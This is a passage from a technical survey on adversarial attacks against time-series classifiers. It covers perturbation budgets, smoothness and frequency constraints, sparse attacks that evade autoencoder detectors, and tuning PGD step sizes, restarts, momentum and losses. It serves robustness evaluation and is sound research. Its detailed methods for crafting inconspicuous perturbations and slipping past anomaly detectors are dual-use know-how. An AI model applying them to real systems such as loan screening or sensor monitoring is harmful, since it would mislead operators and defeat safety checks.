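A one-frame attack needs 100 times the amplitude of an attack on the whole recording. The linear estimate is unlikely to be accurate at such amplitudes, but the table shows why a model can pass a one-frame test at ε = 0.2 and still be fragile. The difference in amplitude is smaller if the gradient is concentrated in a few readings, as it is in many recurrent networks.

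An evaluator may also exclude some positions or channels from the perturbation. Fink and colleagues require the change to be zero on padding, because no sensor produces those values. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) studies an attacker who wants to distort the forecast for one series but cannot alter that series, only a small number of others. The same rule would suit a classifier whose most important sensor the attacker cannot access.

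### Why a small change can be conspicuous

The L∞ and L2 norms of a perturbation do not depend on the order of the readings. For example, adding 0.2 to every reading in a recording of 100 readings gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.2 and an L2 norm of 2. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.2 gives the same norms, but it produces a saw-tooth pattern instead of raising the whole curve slightly. The absolute differences between neighbouring changes sum to 0 in the first case and 39.6 in the second.

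Sign steps often produce something close to the second pattern, because the gradient's sign can flip from one reading to the next while the step size stays the same. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, compare FGSM on images and on time series, and note that the extreme values disappear among an image's pixels but form sharp, visible peaks on a curve. Wang, Du and colleagues changed one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heart trace by 37.72 percent, and found the pixel hard to notice but the altered reading obvious. Gu and colleagues suggest that changing one point of a time series is more like changing a whole row of an image.

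Researchers have responded by adding conditions to the norm budget. Baronov and colleagues name temporal dependence, smoothness and feasibility in the application as constraints that matter more for sequences than for images. Any such condition rules out some perturbations, so it cannot make the best possible attack more successful. If a paper reports that a more restricted attack succeeds more often, the gain must come from a better search, a better objective, or weak settings in the attacks it was compared with.

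### Smoothness

The usual smoothness condition penalises differences between neighbouring changes. Dong and colleagues tested the Smooth Gradient Method (SGM), an attack by Pialla and colleagues that does this. In simplified form, it minimises

attack loss + a · ‖δ‖₂ + b · (|δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + … )

The attack loss is low when the model predicts a randomly chosen wrong class. The second term keeps the change small, and the third keeps it smooth. The weights a and b set how much success the attacker gives up to make the change smaller or smoother.

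SWAP, Dong and colleagues' own attack, changes the attack loss instead. It is designed to make the second-ranked class slightly more probable than the first. If the model's two highest probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the target distribution assigns 0.48(p₁ + p₂) to the first class and 0.52(p₁ + p₂) to the second, and keeps the other classes' probabilities unchanged. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.06, the targets are about 0.46 and 0.50. The attack then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from these targets to the model's output.

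The attacks targeted InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, using the UCR archive, a public collection of 128 time-series datasets. The L∞ budget was 0.1, and the iterative attacks took 1,000 steps. GM is SGM without its two penalties.

| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 1.98 |
| BIM | 43.5% | 1.13 |
| GM | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| GM with size penalty | 37.4% | 0.63 |
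| SGM (size and smoothness penalties) | 32.4% | 0.57 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 0.77 |
| SWAP with size penalty | 52.3% | 0.54 |

The size penalty reduced GM's success rate by about 7 percentage points, and the smoothness penalty reduced it by a further 5. Adding a size penalty to SWAP reduced its success rate by only about 1 point, probably because SWAP already needed smaller changes. Success fell sharply once the penalty's weight exceeded 0.01, and reached zero above 0.5.

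SWAP has no smoothness term, so its advantage over SGM doesn't show that an attack can be made smooth without lowering its success rate. Much of the advantage probably comes from SWAP's choice of target class, since a randomly chosen class may be far from the model's current prediction. The absolute success rates also need caution, because BIM succeeded slightly less often than FGSM despite having the same budget and 1,000 steps. This suggests that at least some of these attacks fell well short of the most effective perturbation within the budget.

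### Frequency limits

A smoothness penalty removes rapid oscillation, whereas Gu and colleagues remove slow components, because they think people notice a level shift or a square wave more easily than fast oscillation, which resembles noise. Their attack, SFAttack, applies a discrete cosine transform to each proposed change, sets the lowest-frequency quarter of the coefficients to zero, inverts the transform, and rescales the result to the change's original L2 norm.

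SFAttack also concentrates the change on a shapelet, the stretch of a recording that best separates one class from the others. With g_s as the part of the gradient inside the shapelet and g_r as the rest, the change before filtering is

g_s/‖g_s‖₂ + 0.1 · g_r/‖g_r‖₂

"Local" is relative here because the shapelets covered half the recording. Like SWAP, the attack targets a similar class rather than any wrong class.

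Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on three datasets and three classifiers. They report that it matched the success of existing attacks with perturbations about 17.4 percent smaller in L2 size. Against a convolutional classifier of heart traces, for example, PGD succeeded on 84.6 percent of recordings with an average L2 size of 13.3, and SFAttack succeeded on 83.5 percent with an average of 10.3. These sizes can't be on the same scale as the stated budget of 0.25, so they are useful only for comparing attacks with each other.

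The frequency filter seems to have barely affected SFAttack's success rate. Against InceptionTime on heart traces, the attack succeeded on 82.6 percent of recordings with the filter and 82.5 percent without it, while the filter more than halved the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Replacing the shapelets with random segments also made little difference to success, but it raised the perturbation's L2 size from 13.3 to 15.3.

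High-frequency changes are harder to see in a noisy recording than in a smooth one. Gu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both relied on numerical measures and example plots, and neither group asked people to judge the altered recordings, so the two papers don't settle which kind of change is easier to hide. High-frequency changes are also vulnerable to filtering. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) reports that Gaussian smoothing and added noise both significantly lowered attack success, and that added noise worked particularly well against high-frequency distortion. It also found that constraining the frequencies of a perturbation can make attacks markedly more effective.

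An attack that limits its changes to frequencies still needs a limit on the changes to the readings. Changing one frequency affects the whole recording, and changes to many frequencies can add up at a single moment. For example, altering each of 100 Fourier coefficients by 0.1, with their phases aligned, can produce a single spike of height 1. The L2 size of the change is 1 in both time and frequency, but the largest change is ten times as great in time. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength of its frequency edits for each window to keep the change to the readings within the budget.

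### Few changed positions

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to evade an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal recordings and flags those it reconstructs badly. They found that the L2 norm of the perturbation had to stay below about 0.08 to escape detection on UWave, a dataset of hand gestures. An L2 constraint reduced the attack success rate on that dataset from 48.7 to 18.5 percent.

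Their alternative, BlackTreeS, limits the number of altered positions. It seeks a change that minimises

L(x + δ, ỹ) + λ‖δ‖₀, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ỹ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and λ is the price of each altered position. The default ε was 0.3. Counting altered positions isn't a differentiable operation, so BlackTreeS uses a search instead. It divides the recording into large regions, keeps those that affect the output most, and subdivides them until it reaches single positions. It alters these, and adds more if the label hasn't changed. It is a black-box attack, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

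For a fixed L2 size, a perturbation can have a larger amplitude if it changes fewer positions. The amplitude is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positions changed, so altering one position in 50 instead of all of them raises it about sevenfold, less than the roughly fiftyfold increase that Ding and colleagues estimate.

Against an LSTM on UWave, BlackTreeS succeeded on 27.3 percent of recordings, compared with 19.3 percent for the best earlier black-box attacks. The autoencoder's detection rate fell from 90.9 to 6.8 percent. The test set had only 88 recordings, so the gain in success is seven recordings. The drop in detection is far too large to be chance. Averaged over five classifiers, success rose from 52.3 to 57.5 percent and detection fell from 91.8 to 14.3 percent.

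The choice of positions mattered. When Ding and colleagues altered the same number of positions at random, average success on UWave fell to 27.5 percent and detection rose to 49.8 percent. The sparsity limit itself can't explain the higher success, which they attribute to better gradient estimates. White-box PGD could alter every position but reached only 21.6 percent success on the LSTM, so it evidently missed effective changes within its budget.

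A person may notice a few large changes that an autoencoder fails to detect, as the altered heart trace shows. An evaluator who requires an attack to be stealthy needs to specify who or what should fail to detect it.

### Consistency across overlapping windows

When a classifier labels overlapping windows, as CERN's does, an attacker who optimises each window separately may raise a reading by 0.2 in one window and lower the same reading by 0.2 in the next, and no single recording could contain both changes.

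To rule this out, the attacker must apply the same change, pₜ, to time step t in every window that contains it. The attacker then maximises the total loss over all windows. The gradient for pₜ is the sum of the gradients from the windows that contain t, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* uses this sum in its attack. Its windows are 96 steps long and advance one step at a time, so most time steps belong to 96 windows.

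In the paper's test on road-traffic data, attacks were much weaker when they had to change each reading the same way in every window. With separate changes for each window, FGSM raised one network's forecasting error by 86 percent, PGD by 60 percent and the strongest attack by 105 percent. When the researchers made FGSM consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading, the increase fell to 3.8 percent. Their own consistent method, which uses the summed gradients, raised the error by 15.5 percent. The unrestricted results therefore greatly overstated what an attacker could do by altering the recording itself. These results are for forecasting, and the researchers leave classification to future work.

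The single perturbation that Fink and colleagues optimised for CERN's classifier meets the same condition. They call an error that lasts only one window spurious, because operators look at the trend over many windows. They define a run of errors as smooth if the class probabilities change by less than a set amount between consecutive windows. This condition applies to the classifier's output, whereas SGM's penalty applies to the perturbation.

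### Justifying a range of ε

Measurement noise is the most direct basis for a budget. Fink and colleagues suggest a multiple of each channel's noise standard deviation, large enough to cover the noise with high probability. The right multiple depends on the recording's length. If the noise is Gaussian, three standard deviations cover 99.7 percent of individual readings. But a full CERN window has 1,260 readings over two channels, so on average three or four of them would exceed that limit. The budget has to be about 4.5 standard deviations to cover every reading in 99 percent of windows.

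A budget of this size lets the attack move every reading by 4.5 standard deviations at once, which makes the perturbation's L2 norm 4.5 times that of typical noise. Resistance to the attack is therefore good evidence that the model tolerates noise, but a model that fails under attack may tolerate noise too, as the earlier comparison with random noise showed. Adding an L2 limit slightly above σ√T would bring the budget closer to real noise.

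Physical limits can further narrow the set of allowed perturbations. A sensor has a lowest and highest possible reading, a fixed resolution, and often a maximum rate of change. A perturbed recording that violates any of these limits can't have come from the sensor, however small the perturbation's norm.

The perturbation budget ε has an upper limit, because a change that turns a normal recording into a faulty one isn't an adversarial attack. If two recordings with different correct labels are a distance d apart, some altered recording lies within d/2 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. The largest ε in a test should therefore be less than half the smallest such distance, after the evaluator removes mislabeled recordings.

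People can also judge whether a change is noticeable or alters the meaning. Wang, Du and colleagues propose a numerical substitute, the Camouflage Coefficient. It divides the altered recording's distance from the average of its true class by its distance from the average of the class the model now assigns, with both distances adjusted for how spread out the classes are. A value above 1 means that the recording is now closer to the wrong class than to its true class, so the misclassification is no longer surprising. On ten UCR datasets, FGSM averaged 1.08, PGD 0.99 and TSFool, their own attack, 0.81. They report that human studies with 65 volunteers support the measure.

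TSFool's 87.8 percent success rate isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from selected recordings, while PGD's 76.8 percent comes from the whole test set. TSFool finds recordings that the model mislabels even though they lie deep within their true class, and moves the nearest correctly labeled recordings toward them. Wang, Du and colleagues also describe an extended version that doesn't need this selection.

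Gu and colleagues chose their ε of 0.25 by increasing the budget until success began to level off. This is a reasonable way to find an efficient attack, but the resulting budget reflects the model's weakness, not the disturbances it will face. Success against a more fragile model would level off at a smaller ε, so that model would face an easier test. An evaluator should fix the range of budgets beforehand, for example from one noise standard deviation up to the physical limit, and report success at several points within it.

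### What a real adversary could change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that small-norm budgets rarely match the options of a real attacker. The standard test gives the attacker an input at random and permits only a slight change. Gilmer and colleagues set out five possibilities, of which this is the most restrictive:

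- The attacker must make a change that nobody could notice.
- The attacker may change the input visibly but must preserve its content.
- The attacker may supply any input that looks real.
- The attacker may supply any input that carries a certain content, such as malware that still works.
- The attacker may supply anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of the second case is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to evade automatic detection. The viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. Their example of the third is a voicemail or advertisement that sounds harmless but triggers a voice assistant. The attacker can choose the recording freely, so there is no original to measure a distance from. They ask researchers who make security claims to give at least one realistic case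 that fits their rules.

The objection applies to time series too. Ding and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who manipulates recent transactions to get a classifier's approval. The applicant could change those transactions a lot as long as the history looked plausible, but couldn't alter last year's bank records. An L∞ budget over the whole history restricts the recent entries too much and allows changes to the old ones that the applicant couldn't make. The resulting success rate could be higher or lower than the applicant's real chance of approval.

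The objection is weaker when the purpose isn't security. Gilmer and colleagues criticize security claims and accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. At CERN, the concern is noise and beam fluctuations, and Fink and colleagues can measure both.

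## Setting step size, iterations, starting point and loss

The step size α and the number of iterations K limit how much of the budget ε an attack can use. The starting point and the loss influence where within the budget the attack ends up.

### How far the attack can reach

Under an L∞ budget, one PGD iteration moves a reading by at most α. An attack that starts at the clean recording can therefore move a reading by at most αK in total, and it can use the whole budget only if

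αK ≥ ε

With ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and K = 10, the attack can change each reading by at most 0.1. In the earlier example, with a margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.05 at each of 100 readings, a change of 0.1 per reading lowers the margin by 0.5, so the label doesn't change. A single FGSM step of 0.3 lowers the margin by 1.5, which is enough to change the label.

A common step size is α = ε/K, the budget divided by the number of iterations. Baronov and colleagues use it in their iterative attack. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of two ways to keep iterative FGSM within the budget; the other is to clip the result. With α = ε/K, a reading reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. Each step in the opposite direction reduces the final perturbation by 2α, so a reading with m reversed steps out of K ends at ε(1 − 2m/K).

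The table follows one reading through ten iterations with ε = 0.3, starting from a change of 0:

| Step size | Sign of the gradient | Change after each iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Always positive | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| 0.03 | Always positive | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30 |
| 0.03 | Negative at iterations 4 and 5 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 |
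| 0.075 | Negative at iterations 4 and 5 | 0.075, 0.15, 0.225, 0.15, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Positive below 0.1, negative above | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 |

Two reversals cost the attack 40 percent of the budget when α = ε/K. With α = ε/4 it has enough reach to recover.

The same condition applies to an L2 budget, where α is the length of each step, but changes of direction matter more. If α = ε/K and the attack takes half its steps in one direction and half at right angles to it, the perturbation's length is only 0.71ε.

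When channels have separate budgets, each channel also needs its own step size. With the earlier budgets of 0.5 °C for temperature and 0.02 bar for pressure, a step size of 0.01 in raw units uses a fifth of the temperature budget in ten steps but reaches the pressure limit in two.

### Steps that are too large

In the table's last row, the loss is highest when the reading has changed by 0.1, but the attack never gets near that point. If α is at least 2ε, each step moves every reading with a nonzero gradient to the upper or lower limit of the budget, so the attack tests only recordings in which those readings have changed by exactly ε. This does not weaken the attack on a linear model, for which FGSM is exact.

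A large step can hurt the attack when the loss peaks inside the budget. In the earlier example, where half the readings turn at 0.05, an attack can succeed at ε of about 0.35. At a slightly larger budget of 0.38, a step of α = ε/4 = 0.095 makes the turning readings alternate between 0 and 0.095. The margin then never falls below about 0.04, so the attack fails however long it runs. With α = ε/10 = 0.038, those readings stay closer to 0.05, and the attack succeeds at the tenth iteration.

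Experiments on images don't point to one best step size. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed α of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model tested over a year. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and finds that ε/4 with momentum was most often the strongest.

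*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* used validation data to choose PGD's step size (between 0.001 and 1.0) and number of iterations (100 to 300). At the lowest settings, 100 steps of 0.001, PGD can move the input at most 0.1 from its starting point.

### An ablation on security data

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested step sizes to explain an odd result from their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). In that paper, PGD looked weaker than FGSM against a small feed-forward network that classifies web addresses as phishing or legitimate. Accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30 was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. On UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, the averages were 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under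 FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 on standardised features.

The follow-up kept ten steps and varied α. On UNSW-NB15 the results were:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Furthest reach from the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.713 | Full budget |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.776 | 0.05 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.10 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.724 | 0.20 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.679 | Full budget |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.674 | Full budget |

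PGD also outperformed FGSM on the phishing data when the step size α was 0.05 or more. The FGSM figure here differs from the 0.692 in the original comparison, so the results for different step sizes are best compared only with each other.

Rajhans and Khawarey's explanation contains an arithmetic error. They argue that projection prevents PGD from reaching the edge of the budget when ε is small, and that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so they are too small to use the large budgets fully. At ε = 0.033, a reading with a steady gradient reaches the edge in four steps, and projection then holds it there, where FGSM would also put it. At ε = 0.30, PGD uses at most a third of the budget, while FGSM uses all of it. Ten steps can cover the whole range of budgets only if α is at least 0.03. This fits the results, in which PGD was still weaker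 than FGSM at α = 0.02 but stronger at α = 0.05.

They also describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but the reach condition applies to any data and architecture. They recommend setting α = ε/K for each budget, which removes the main fault but leaves no allowance for reversals. Their strongest setting on UNSW-NB15, α = 0.10, was a third of the largest budget and three times the smallest nonzero one, so overshooting at small budgets evidently did little harm.

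The network takes a fixed list of features as input, such as the length of a web address, and is not a sequence model. A recurrent classifier could respond differently to large steps, especially if changes to late readings alter the gradients of early ones.

### Random starts and restarts

PGD's optional random start shifts each reading by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. It can help if the gradient at the clean recording is close to zero or leads to a poor local maximum.

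A random start also doubles the distance the attack must be able to move a reading, because a reading that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite edge. K must therefore be at least 2ε/α, or eight iterations when α = ε/4. If α = ε/K, readings that start on the wrong side don't reach the edge. When the gradient's sign is constant, the average reading ends at 0.75ε, and on a linear model the attack loses a quarter of its effect. In the example with 100 equal gradients and a margin of 1, FGSM succeeds with a budget of 0.25 because it lowers the margin by 1.25. PGD with a random start and α = ε/K would lower it by only about 0.94 and fail.

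Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and a recording counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. If each run has probability p of success, R independent runs succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. Raising the input increases the score of one wrong class, but not enough to overtake the correct class within the budget. Lowering the input lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. The attack follows whichever wrong class has the higher score, so it fails if it starts in the upper half of the allowed range. Each run has a 50 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 75 percent. In a version where fewer starting points lead to success, the chance for two runs falls to 25 percent. This implies about 13 percent per run, so the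 attack would need 21 runs to reach a 95 percent chance of success.

Their alternative, MultiTargeted, uses each run to raise the score of one particular wrong class relative to the correct one. It always succeeds in two runs in this example. They prove that, for any linear model and convex budget, it finds the best attack in as many runs as there are wrong classes. It offers no such advantage for a classifier with two labels, which has only one wrong class.

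On real networks, the better strategy depended on how linear the model was around its inputs. With equal computation, MultiTargeted reduced a CIFAR-10 image classifier to 44.05 percent accuracy, compared with 44.51 percent for ordinary PGD. On a digit classifier that was far less linear, ordinary PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21 percent, compared with 88.43 percent for MultiTargeted. These gaps are small because each attack used a very large number of restarts. On the CIFAR-10 models, adding restarts to ordinary PGD stopped helping, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to inputs for which a good starting point is very unlikely.

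*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also found that restarts added little, lowering measured robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points across seven image models trained to resist attacks. Whether the same holds for sequence classifiers is an open question, which a few restarts can test with little compute.

### Momentum and decaying steps

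When a gradient keeps changing sign, plain sign steps move a reading back and forth. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum:

gᵏ⁺¹ = μ · gᵏ + ∇L(xᵏ)/‖∇L(xᵏ)‖₁

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(gᵏ⁺¹))

μ determines how much of the past sum to keep. If a reading's normalised gradient alternates between 0.004 and −0.002, plain steps cancel out. With μ = 1, the running sum is 0.004, 0.002, 0.006, 0.004 and so on, so the reading moves steadily in the direction of the larger gradients. The drawback is that the reading is slow to change direction. If the gradient is 0.004 for ten iterations and then stays at −0.004, the reading keeps moving in the old direction for nine more iterations.

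Shrinking the steps over time counters overshooting. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, point out that a sign step is the same as a gradient step of size α/|g|, where g is the reading's gradient. If α = 0.03, this effective step size is 0.6 when the gradient is 0.05 and 30 when it is 0.001. It therefore grows as the reading approaches a peak, when it should shrink. Their method prevents the factor that multiplies each reading's momentum from increasing, and also reduces α in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the iteration number. They prove that the loss at the average of the points visited approaches the best loss at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the total number of iterations, provided the loss is concave within the budget. Deep networks satisfy that condition approximately at best.

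Their motivating experiment is less relevant to white-box testing because they ran iterative FGSM on one image network and tested the resulting images on another. Success on the second network fell from 37.1 percent after 2 iterations to 15.5 percent after 20. They attribute the drop to overshooting and oscillation, but the attack may also have become too specific to the first network. Tao, Bao and colleagues note that iterative FGSM succeeds more often than FGSM on the network it attacks but transfers worse to others.

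In a white-box attack, an evaluator can check the label after every iteration and keep any success, so that the success rate doesn't fall as the same run continues. Without this check, the attack in the table's last row would report different results for odd and even numbers of iterations. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries didn't check for success during the run.

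Gowal and colleagues usually start tuning with Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with separate scaling for each input element. They start with a step size of 0.1, then reduce it to 0.01 after half the iterations and 0.001 after three quarters. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a single step in the first phase can cross the whole budget, while later steps are about ε/3 and then ε/30. They found Adam less sensitive to step size than sign steps, although sign steps sometimes worked better on models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid. Both methods are worth trying on LSTMs, which use sigmoids in their gates.

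### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD reduces the step size only when progress slows. The evaluator chooses the number of iterations, and fixed rules set the rest:

1. Start with α = 2ε, large enough to reach any face of the budget in one step.
2. Take gradient steps with momentum, and remember the point with the highest loss so far.
3. At each checkpoint, halve α if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
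4. Also halve α if it stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After any halving, continue from the remembered point.

Auto-PGD's momentum differs slightly from the formula above. The attack combines 75 percent of the newly computed move with 25 percent of the previous one, then projects the result back into the budget.

For K = 100, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early gaps are long so that the attack can explore the whole budget before it refines one region. With ε = 0.3, the initial step size α is 0.6. If α halves at each of the first three checkpoints, it falls to 0.3 after iteration 22, 0.15 after iteration 41 and 0.075 (ε/4) after iteration 57.

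Auto-PGD's checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, K, so a longer run also behaves differently from the start. Croce and Hein found that with a larger K the loss rose more slowly but ended higher. With every fixed step size they tried, from 2ε to ε/100, the loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's result.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 image models, but the average gain was modest. Average robust accuracy was 54.84 percent under the best single fixed-step version and 54.00 percent under Auto-PGD.

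Doldo and colleagues got a different result on seven newer models. PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 was stronger than Auto-PGD on five of them, and on four of those five the gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's averages. Doldo and colleagues used the existing software without tuning it to the new models, so the set-up may have caused the gaps rather than the step rule. An evaluator can run both attacks and count a recording as misclassified if either succeeds.

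The rule is not specific to images. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) ran Auto-PGD and other attacks on 14 kinds of time-series classifier, including LSTMs and the related gated recurrent units.

### Cross-entropy or a margin loss

Cross-entropy has a gradient that becomes very small when the model is confident. Write zᵢ for the raw score of class i, pᵢ for its probability, and y for the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy is then a sum over the wrong classes:

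∇L = Σ pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

The weights pᵢ add up to 1 − p_y, so they all shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The margin loss is the negative of the margin. Its gradient is ∇(zᵢ − z_y) for the leading wrong class, with a weight of 1 at any level of confidence. For two classes, the weights are:

| Margin | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight under the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
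| 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

Shrinking the gradient doesn't by itself affect a sign step, because 0.000045 has the same sign as 1. It also doesn't affect an L2 step that the attack rescales to a fixed length, but it would severely slow an attack that follows the unscaled gradient.

Rounding is a bigger problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The computed gradient then loses the part that lowers the correct class's score and keeps the part that raises the wrong class's score, so it can point in a poor direction. Above a margin of about 103, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero.

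This gets worse when the recurrent gradient shrinks as it passes back through the sequence. In the earlier one-unit network, using 16-bit arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero about 160 steps back without the cross-entropy weight, but roughly 65 steps back with the weight at a margin of 10.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on an image model whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided all the model's scores by a constant, which never changes the predicted label, PGD measured the model's robustness much more accurately. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on voting systems, also traced zero gradients at the softmax layer to 32-bit arithmetic and recorded them over 20 PGD steps.

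The choice of loss made more difference than the step rule in Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 models:

| Loss | Robust accuracy, best fixed-step PGD | Robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average by more than four percentage points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. Some of these models had defences that obscured the gradient. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed equally well on most models, though the margin loss was sometimes slightly better.

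The DLR loss divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin loss from −3 to −300 but leaves the DLR loss at −3/8. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a classifier whose only classes are "normal" and "fault".

With two classes, the attacker can minimise cross-entropy for the wrong label instead of maximising it for the correct one. The weight is then p_y instead of 1 − p_y, so it is close to 1 when the model is confident in the correct label.

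The loss in SWAP, the time-series attack by Dong and colleagues, avoids the problem in a similar way. Its gradient with respect to each score is the model's probability minus the target probability. In the earlier example, where the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06, those gradients are about 0.44 and −0.44. They shrink only as the model's probabilities approach their targets.

Another remedy is to rescale the scores at every iteration. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, build on a loss that divides the scores by the current gap between the top two, multiplies them by a constant t, and then applies cross-entropy. The earlier version used t = 1, but they choose t to minimise a bound on the rounding error. They report stronger attacks on three image datasets than with cross-entropy, the margin loss,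 DLR or t = 1. For two classes, their bound is lowest at t of about 1.28 until the attack succeeds. The gradient's weight at that value is only about 3 percent larger than at t = 1, so most of the benefit comes from the rescaling rather than the choice of t.

### Between the first step and the last

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every iteration of PGD on a small convolutional network for 28 × 28 images of clothing. The attack started at a random point and took 20 steps of 0.25ε. These steps could move a pixel up to 5ε in total, more than enough to cross the allowed range if it started on the wrong side. Durgule compared an ordinary model with two trained on adversarial examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each model.

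The average loss rose rapidly on the ordinary model and much more slowly on the models trained at 0.1 and 0.2, and it levelled off before step 20 on all three. The ordinary model misclassified most images after the first update. The model trained at 0.1 failed over a wider range of steps, and some images took many steps to be misclassified. The model trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

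Durgule also measured how well consecutive gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2, though the latter's alignment increased later. When alignment is that low, many gradient signs probably change between steps, so an attack with α = ε/K would likely fall short of ε.

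Under attacks with ε = 0.1, Durgule's two trained models ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and had similar robust accuracies, 73 and 75 percent. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, but bases this on comparing those losses with the robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which were 8 and 68 percent. The loss curves are still useful for checking whether an attack has levelled off, as these attacks had.

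### Computing cost and when to stop

An attack with K iterations and R starting points needs K × R forward and K × R backward passes for each recording and budget. Testing 1,000 recordings at ten budgets, with K = 100 and R = 5, takes up to five million forward and five million backward passes.

A recurrent network must also process the T time steps in order on each pass. With 630 readings, 100 iterations take 63,000 sequential updates forward and as many backward. A ten-layer convolutional network processes all time steps in parallel, so the same 100 iterations take only 1,000 sequential layer computations each way. The backward pass through a recurrent network also needs the hidden states from every time step, so memory use grows with T.

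Restarts are independent and can run in parallel if there is enough memory, whereas each iteration needs the result of the previous one. For a long recurrent model, five runs of 100 iterations can therefore finish much sooner than one run of 500, although both compute the same number of gradients. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one start, then adding as many restarts as the computing budget allows.

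Stopping each run as soon as the label changes saves most of the computation on fragile models, because successful attacks tend to succeed early. With α = ε/4, Doldo and colleagues found that the median successful attack took two or three iterations on each of 12 image models trained to resist attacks. A few images needed many more iterations, in some cases thousands.

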